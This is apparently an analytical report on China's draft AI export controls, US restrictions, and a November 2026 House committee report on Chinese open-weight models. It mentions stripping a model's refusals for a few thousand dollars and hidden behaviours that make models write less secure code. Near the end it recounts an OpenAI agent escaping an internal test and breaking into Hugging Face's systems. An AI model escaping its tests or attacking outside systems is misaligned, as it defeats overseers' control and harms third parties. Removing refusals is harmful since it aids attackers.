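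Few models are that large. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. It would exceed the threshold if the ministry counts all of them, as seems likely, but not if it counts only the active ones. The small versions of Qwen that fit on a graphics card are far below the threshold either way.

#### Which exports would need a licence

The commerce ministry told reporters the same day that the test under the rules is whether restricted technology itself moves from China to another country. When someone in Chicago sends a question to a model on a server in Hangzhou, the answer goes to Chicago but the model stays in Hangzhou.

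| Case | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A foreign customer uses a restricted model through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version runs on the customer's own device | Outside the controls |
| A Chinese company runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A Chinese company installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |
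| A developer publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Automatic licence |
| The weights or research are already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry described the automatic licence as "即报即出", which means roughly that a company can export as soon as it has filed. In principle, a developer publishing a successor to Qwen3.8 would face some paperwork but almost no delay. Qwen3.8 is already public, so an American company that has downloaded it would not be affected.

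The House chairmen worried most about data when a company uses a Chinese developer's API, and self-hosting removes most of that danger. Under the draft, however, the Chinese government would leave the API alone and supervise the release of weights, which self-hosting requires. An American bank that will only use a Chinese model on its own servers would therefore rely on the one route for which Beijing is creating a licence.

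This matters little while the licence is automatic. But a government that requires a licence for every large release will know about each release beforehand, and it could later grant fewer licences.

The controls are least clear about hacking ability. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can find software flaws and build attacks on them, although Zhipu sells it as a general model. If the ministry counts such a model as technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, the model's successor would need a licence regardless of size. If the ministry counts it as technology for generating malicious code, Zhipu presumably couldn't release the successor abroad at all. If both items cover only specialised tools, the controls would not cover the models that have worried American and British testers most.

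#### Reasons for the controls

The ministry called the revision routine because it has changed the catalogue several times since 2001, and said the revision was not directed at any particular country. It gave two main reasons for the AI items. One was safety, because criminals or other non-state groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure. The other was support for open-source development, which explains the exemptions. The ministry also promised easier exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, through which China wants to help poorer countries develop their AI.

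Reuters interpreted the draft more politically, as China's latest move in its competition with the United States. Cui Fan, a Chinese economics professor and trade expert, came close to agreeing in the *Global Times*, accusing some countries of restricting China's research while forcing it to transfer technology. Cui said the catalogue would help prevent others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced work.

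Both motives are plausible. The concern about malicious code closely resembles American officials' concern about GLM-5.3, and Reuters reported that Anthropic's Mythos had also worried Beijing. But safety doesn't explain why the same proposal covers solar cell manufacturing, which the ministry justified on other grounds. Neither the ministry nor Reuters connected the proposal with the warning about Claude Code, which concerned a foreign program entering China.

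#### The state of the draft in December

The public could comment until 15 November. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal on 2 November, and no final catalogue is known to have been published in the three weeks after the consultation closed. The licences and prohibitions therefore do not seem to have been in force in early December.

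However, a temporary rule already requires exporters to register before they export any of the 40 technologies. It runs from 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, and also applies to exports already under way. Exporters must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. The rule covers sales of a technology, permission to use it abroad, and foreign takeovers of its Chinese owner.

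The rule's published text doesn't specifically mention the release of open weights. A free worldwide licence might count as permission to use the technology abroad, and the ministry has left exporters to judge whether they need to register. Tencent released its open model Hy4 on 4 November, so the rule did not stop all open releases.

### American restrictions already in force

On 16 November the US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced AI chips from companies such as Nvidia. Reuters noted that distillation could weaken the effect of such limits. A former Alibaba engineer said that a laboratory short of computing power can ask an American model a hard question once and use the answer repeatedly in training. The laboratory still needs chips to train and run its own model.

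The rules on Chinese AI coming into the United States are much older than the July events and apply mainly to the government itself.

- **Government devices.** The US Navy and NASA told staff in early 2025 not to use DeepSeek. Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state government devices in January and February of that year, and other states followed.
- **Defence procurement.** The defence authorisation act for 2026, signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to keep DeepSeek's AI off its systems and bars contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon also may not sign contracts with firms on its list of Chinese military companies, which it had extended to Alibaba that month.
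- **The Entity List.** The Commerce Department put Zhipu on this list in January 2025. American companies need a licence to send Zhipu goods, software or technology that fall under the export rules.

None of these measures stops an ordinary private company from using a Chinese model. A contractor might have to keep DeepSeek out of a Pentagon project but could still use it for other customers.

The Entity List restricts exports to listed companies. The House Homeland Security Committee stressed that Zhipu is on the list, but Americans can still download Zhipu's model weights, as CAISI did for its tests. This casts some doubt on the claim, made to Axios in July, that listing more Chinese laboratories would effectively bar Americans from their models. Sending information to Zhipu is riskier, because an engineer who pasted controlled technical data into a request to Zhipu's API might well break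 the export rules.

The Commerce Department has powers that could reach private users. In 2024, it used its authority over foreign technology to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A ban on a Chinese company's app or API could work in much the same way, but a ban on model weights that companies have already copied to their own machines would be far harder to enforce.

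### Bills before Congress

Several bills from 2025 would go further than the existing rules. None of them appears to have become law by early December 2026.

| Bill | Main effect | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | Bans DeepSeek's app from federal devices | Coming in |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Creates a list of AI from China and other adversaries, and keeps it out of federal agencies, with exceptions | Coming in |
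| Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act | Bans trade in AI technology with China | Both |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to verify the location of exported chips | Going out |

Moolenaar, one of the two chairmen behind the House inquiry, was a sponsor of the No Adversarial AI Act. Some federal agencies had already banned DeepSeek, and the act would extend the ban to Chinese models in general across the federal government. Private companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash could continue to use them.

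Senator Josh Hawley's decoupling bill is the only one of the four that would clearly affect them. It would prohibit anyone in the United States from importing Chinese AI technology, which would plausibly include downloading a new version of Qwen. The bill would face the objections about free speech and enforcement that analysts raised in July.

All four bills were more than a year old when the NVDB issued its notice, so they can't have been a response to it. Any bill that both chambers haven't passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

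## The House committees' report of November 2026

The House inquiry ended on 20 November 2026 with a 50-page report called *Beijing's AI Playbook*. The two chairmen want the United States to develop its own competitive open-weight models, find out where Chinese models are already running, and keep Chinese models out of federal work and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. They do not seem to have asked for a general ban on private use, which many American startups had feared in the summer.

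The report has no legal force. The two chairmen, both Republicans, produced it jointly, according to Bot Mutiny's *House Committees Say Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor Maker Anysphere Use Chinese Open-Weight* (2026). They call the three companies they studied "illustrative, not exhaustive", and apparently accuse none of them of breaking the law. They went further in their publicity, where the full headline of the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) adds that China is trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

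Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash gave the committees documents, including records of their internal evaluations, and briefed the staff. The House Homeland Security Committee also lists among its sources classified briefings, consultations with leading AI developers and cybersecurity executives, closed roundtables with federal agencies, industry and academics, and published research. The companies' evidence is the most valuable because outsiders could not have learned most of it otherwise. The classified material, some of it in a separate annex, is of little help to ordinary readers, who can't tell how much it influenced the conclusions.

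### Wide use and the missing American alternative

The committees' first finding is that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. The claim about tracking is well supported, since companies can use these models without paying a Chinese developer.

That also makes it hard to show that the use is widespread. The committees relied on their three examples and on the 41% Chinese share of model downloads, which is a worldwide figure. Chinese state media make much the same claim. In August a commentary in the *People's Daily* put the Chinese share of the tokens that American companies use each week at over 30%, with a peak of 46%, but gave no source. A high figure suits both the chairmen and Beijing, so their agreement is weak evidence that the use is widespread.

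The second finding is that companies choose these models for their cost, adaptability and near-frontier performance, and that no American open-weight model competes at the same price and quality. This is the best supported of the five findings. It matches what the companies say, and the best American open-weight model ranked only tenth on the list the committees used. Commentators outside Congress agree about the gap. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wrote that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, calls Chinese laboratories the global default for such models in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

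Some American companies are trying to catch up. OODA Loop's *The Race to Build an American Alternative to Cheap AI From China* describes Arcee AI, a startup that in late 2025 bet much of its remaining cash on an open-weight model and completed the main training run in 33 days. Arcee showed that a small American company can make a cheap model for others to download, but not yet that many customers would choose that model over Qwen or Kimi.

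### American data in Chinese models

According to the third finding, much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms are helping to supply training data. The committees support the first claim by citing the security agencies' September advisory, which is weak evidence of how much the outputs of American models contributed to that progress. The chairmen nevertheless write in their foreword that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap.

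The claim about data suppliers is newer. The committees cite a *Forbes* report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from Chinese laboratories. Such a firm might pay experienced programmers to solve several thousand coding problems and explain each step, then sell the solutions as training material. IANS reports that the chairmen want closer scrutiny of these sales.

The two claims don't fit together very well. If Chinese laboratories really spend half a billion dollars a year on American training data, some of their progress comes from work they bought openly. That isn't theft or illicit distillation, though it may still worry a government that wants to stay ahead.

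### Open weights as a state strategy

The fourth finding is the longest, at about seven pages. The committees argue that Beijing spreads open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them, supports this with state policy and capital, and has begun to make money from it.

The committees cite an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy described the approach as combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", or making it hard for users to leave. The committees add that the leading developers can afford their heavy losses because of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. An annex covers this support.

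This is good evidence that the Chinese government wants foreigners to use Chinese models and helps pay for them, but weaker evidence that it planned the whole development. Researchers at a state academy may be describing what companies already do, or recommending a policy nobody has adopted. Heavy losses are also common among American AI companies.

The open releases may have other explanations. Stanford HAI found that a wide range of actors make Chinese open-weight models, with different commercial strategies whose long-term viability is uncertain. That looks more like many companies searching for a business than one plan being carried out. The News' *China’s open source dominance threatens US AI lead* reports that, in the view of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, openness helps China innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power. If so, Chinese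 laboratories have a good reason to publish weights even if they don't care whether Airbnb depends on their models.

Beijing may be undecided about open-weight models. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that the world must encourage open source. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that the next part of the speech called for security and control, and concluded that China had not yet settled the balance between openness and control. A week after the speech, Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, wrote that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would include these models. The chairmen could answer that a government seeking dependence would also first give the models away and later limit access to the best ones. The evidence so far is consistent with either indecision or a plan to create dependence.

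#### The licence changes

The committees claim that China has started to collect on its investment, citing new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. A startup could still download such a model and use it for free. Once it grew past the limit in the licence, it would have to ask the developer for terms, and the developer could demand a fee or refuse.

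The American company Meta also used such a clause in 2023, when its licence for the open-weight model Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission. The Chinese changes therefore look like ordinary attempts to earn money from successful customers, though the Chinese state could benefit too.

Companies could normally keep their old versions on the old terms. This would work better for a company that uses a Chinese model to summarise support calls than for one that uses it to write code, because the second company's competitors would soon be using better models.

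### Risks that ordinary tests may miss

The committees' fifth finding is that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that these models can differ from others in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. Most of the evidence supports the first claim.

The main example is Zhipu's GLM-5.3. According to the committees, it costs an estimated $4,400 to reduce the share of harmful requests the model refuses from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. An earlier account put the cost at $1,200. A criminal group could easily afford either amount.

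In the foreword, the chairmen attribute the comparison between GLM-5.3 and the withheld Claude Mythos Preview to "an American frontier AI developer" without naming Anthropic, so readers may not realise that the tester competes with Zhipu. They also write that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their own example suggests a gap of about five months, which is only slightly shorter.

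As evidence of hidden differences in behaviour, the committees cite the finding that politically sensitive words made some Chinese models write less secure code. This effect was measured, but it falls far short of a planted trigger.

The committees also looked at Chinese military procurement. In July 2026 a tender for a cyber training facility of the People's Liberation Army required the integration of DeepSeek. A second military project was to use models from four Chinese companies on an isolated network. The committees added that major American companies use some of the same model families. These projects are weak evidence about the models, because an army can download open weights without the developer's help, just as Airbnb can. Direct cooperation between a developer and the military would matter more. One annex deals with Zhipu and the army's Cyberspace Force.

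The committees take a softer position on data than Moolenaar did in his April statement. They now accept that user data is much less likely to go directly to China if a company runs the model on American servers.

### The twelve recommendations

The committees sort their 12 recommendations into five groups, which roughly follow the findings.

| Group | Problem it addresses | Length |
|---|---|---|
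| A. Build the American alternative | American companies lack a competitive open-weight model | About 1 page |
| B. Know what is running | Nobody can trace the Chinese models in use | About 3 pages |
| C. Share threat information and strengthen defences | Attackers can use capable models | About 5 pages |
| D. Impose costs on illicit extraction | Chinese laboratories distill American models without permission | About 1 page |
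| E. Set durable rules and work with allies | Short-term measures in one country may not last or suffice | About 1 page |

The chairmen give most space to defences, which is the right emphasis if hacking is the most urgent danger. A criminal can download GLM-5.3 whether or not DoorDash uses Kimi, so restrictions on American companies would not prevent that. The recommendations also include systematic government evaluation of Chinese models. This would require publishing the kind of results on propaganda and censorship that, according to Representative Khanna, the government's testing institute had stopped releasing.

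#### An American open-weight initiative

The chairmen call for a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt. If it succeeded, it could have more effect than any restriction, because companies would have less reason to choose a Chinese model.

The initiative would need steady funding, or a business that pays for new versions, because Chinese laboratories release new models every few months and an American model that matched Kimi in spring could look dated by autumn. It would also have to deal with a conflict in the report, because criminals could misuse a capable American open-weight model too. Hedlin wants the government to make *safer* open-weight models a national priority, but refusals that users can easily remove won't achieve this. Developers might have to leave some dangerous material out of the training data, and perhaps accept a less capable model.

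In October, the Manhattan Institute proposed another approach, a legal safe harbour for open weights. A safe harbour generally protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The proposal would cost the government much less than paying for training, and would help if American developers are withholding weights for fear of lawsuits. It would do little if they keep their best weights private because selling access is more profitable, which seems at least as likely.

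#### An AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials lists the models in a product and their origins. Software companies already make similar lists of the components in ordinary programs, and the US government has encouraged its suppliers to provide them since 2021. The committees also want a provenance standard, which would specify what the record of a model's origin must contain.

For example, a hospital that buys an assistant to book appointments may currently know only the product's name. A bill of materials might show that the assistant runs on a model that an Ohio firm adapted from a particular version of Qwen, and that an American cloud company hosts it. If researchers later found a flaw in that version, the hospital would know that it might be affected. This would be useful even to people who think the danger from Chinese models is exaggerated.

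The list is hard to verify because weights carry no reliable label of their origin. Someone who has both models' weights can often recognise an adapted copy, since light retraining leaves most of the numbers close to the original. But Cursor's customers don't have the weights of Composer 2, and the model's Chinese origin came out only through a label in network traffic.

Distillation is even harder because it copies no weights. If the standard requires Thinking Machines to list Kimi as a source of its model Inkling, many American models may count as partly Chinese, and by the same reasoning several Chinese models would count as partly American. If it doesn't, the list will omit one way political slant can pass from one model to another.

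#### The bar on Chinese models

The chairmen want federal agencies and contractors working for them to stop using models developed in China, with waivers only in narrow cases. They also want to keep such models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure.

The federal part would extend existing rules, which at the national level mostly concern the Pentagon and DeepSeek. For example, a consulting firm whose programmers use Composer 2 to write software for the Department of Agriculture would have to know that Composer 2 came from Kimi and use another model for that project. The ban therefore depends on something like the bill of materials. It could also affect work outside the government, because a supplier may find it simpler to drop Chinese models altogether than to maintain a separate version for federal customers.

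Still, the proposal seems narrower than the rule for Huawei. Since 2020 federal agencies have generally been barred from contracting with companies that use Huawei equipment as a substantial part of any system, even in work unrelated to the government. The committees' proposal covers only work done under the contract, so a company could presumably sell one service to an agency and keep using Kimi in another.

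The infrastructure part is the bigger legal step because it could reach private companies that have no federal customers. Its effect would depend on the definition of "high-risk". The definition would probably exclude an electricity company's chatbot for billing questions and would surely include an agent that can disconnect part of the grid. A model that writes code for the grid's control software is less clear. It would not control the grid itself, but its mistakes could end up in the software that does.

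### The comparison with Huawei and ZTE

The chairmen begin their foreword with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that their products threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying them because they were affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" the equipment. The chairmen tell a similar story about DJI, whose cheap drones spread through farming, policing and utilities before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

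The comparison with Huawei is convincing about how a technology spreads, but much less convincing about what its maker can do afterwards. Companies choose Chinese models for the same reasons that rural carriers chose Huawei, and each company can make a sensible decision for itself while the country becomes more dependent.

| Question | Huawei or ZTE equipment | A downloaded Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
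| Does it need the maker's support? | Usually, for updates and parts | No, though it gradually becomes outdated |
| Can it run offline? | No, because it carries network traffic | Yes |
| Can outsiders examine it? | Partly, usually with the maker's help | They can test it freely but can't read its weights |
| Is it easy to find? | Usually | Often not, once someone has renamed it |
| Is it easy to replace? | No, crews have to change the hardware | Often, but some systems take months |

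*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argued that a developer loses control of a model once it has published the weights. Alibaba can't switch off the copy of Qwen that Airbnb uses or send it a malicious update. A maker of network equipment, by contrast, can stop supplying parts, and its updates may go straight into a working network. The Chinese military project that the committees cite also shows that these models can run without any outside connection.

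From 2010 a centre in Britain inspected Huawei's source code with the company's cooperation. Thousands of people can test Qwen at once without Alibaba's cooperation, but they can't read its weights the way inspectors read source code. A hidden behaviour might therefore be harder to find in a model than in a router, so on this point the comparison with Huawei may understate the problem.

The chairmen argue that removal would be harder this time because renamed copies are harder to trace than a radio on a tower. They are right about the tracing, but once a company knows what it has, replacement is usually much easier. Even DoorDash's slowest replacement, at up to six months, is far shorter than the years of work on rural phone masts. This suggests that good records would prevent much of the cost the chairmen fear.

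Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that China gives the weights away, sells the technology around them and gains from the dependence that follows. This doesn't fit Airbnb well, since an American provider hosts its models and no Chinese company gets paid. It would better fit a government that downloads Qwen and rents Alibaba's cloud servers to run it. The parallel with Huawei may therefore be stronger abroad than in the United States, which would make the committees' recommendation about allies more important than its single page suggests.

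### Reactions and action by December

None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that takes a hard line on China, welcomed the report for explaining the risks of not competing seriously in cheap open models. He also said that companies will "as always" ignore security for the sake of a lower initial cost. The committees' evidence only partly supports this claim. Airbnb had at least put its models on American servers, which deals with the most obvious danger. It is less clear whether the companies tested their models for hidden behaviour.

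China does not seem to have published a prominent official reply to the report by early December. The state-run *Global Times* had already called the inquiry politically driven in August. The *People's Daily* commentary drew on a letter in which an association of nearly 200 Silicon Valley startups opposed limits on Chinese open-weight models. The startups compared such limits to a tax on intelligence that would raise costs and narrow choice.

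The commentary's best argument concerned security. An OpenAI agent had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models. According to the newspaper, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with several leading closed American models, but their safety filters interfered. A Chinese open-weight model then reconstructed the attack within hours. This is a benefit to weigh against the South Korean bank breaches, which the chairmen cite as a warning, though one case doesn't show that open models make the world safer overall.

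American supporters of open weights had also made their case before November. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argued that open weights let customers control their data, test and adapt models, and avoid dependence on one provider. This runs counter to the chairmen's worry about dependence, because a company that holds its own copy of Qwen is in one respect less dependent than one that rents a closed American model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that open models are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that American rules penalising them would let other countries take the lead. The chairmen would probably agree with much of this, since their first group of recommendations aims to produce more open models. They differ mainly in treating a model's nationality as a risk in itself.

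Neither Congress nor the administration appears to have adopted any of the 12 recommendations by early December. The closest measure is a bill that predates the report and does not seem to have become law. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on 6 September that the bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. It resembles the first group of recommendations and one of the two milder measures that analysts in July had preferred to a ban.
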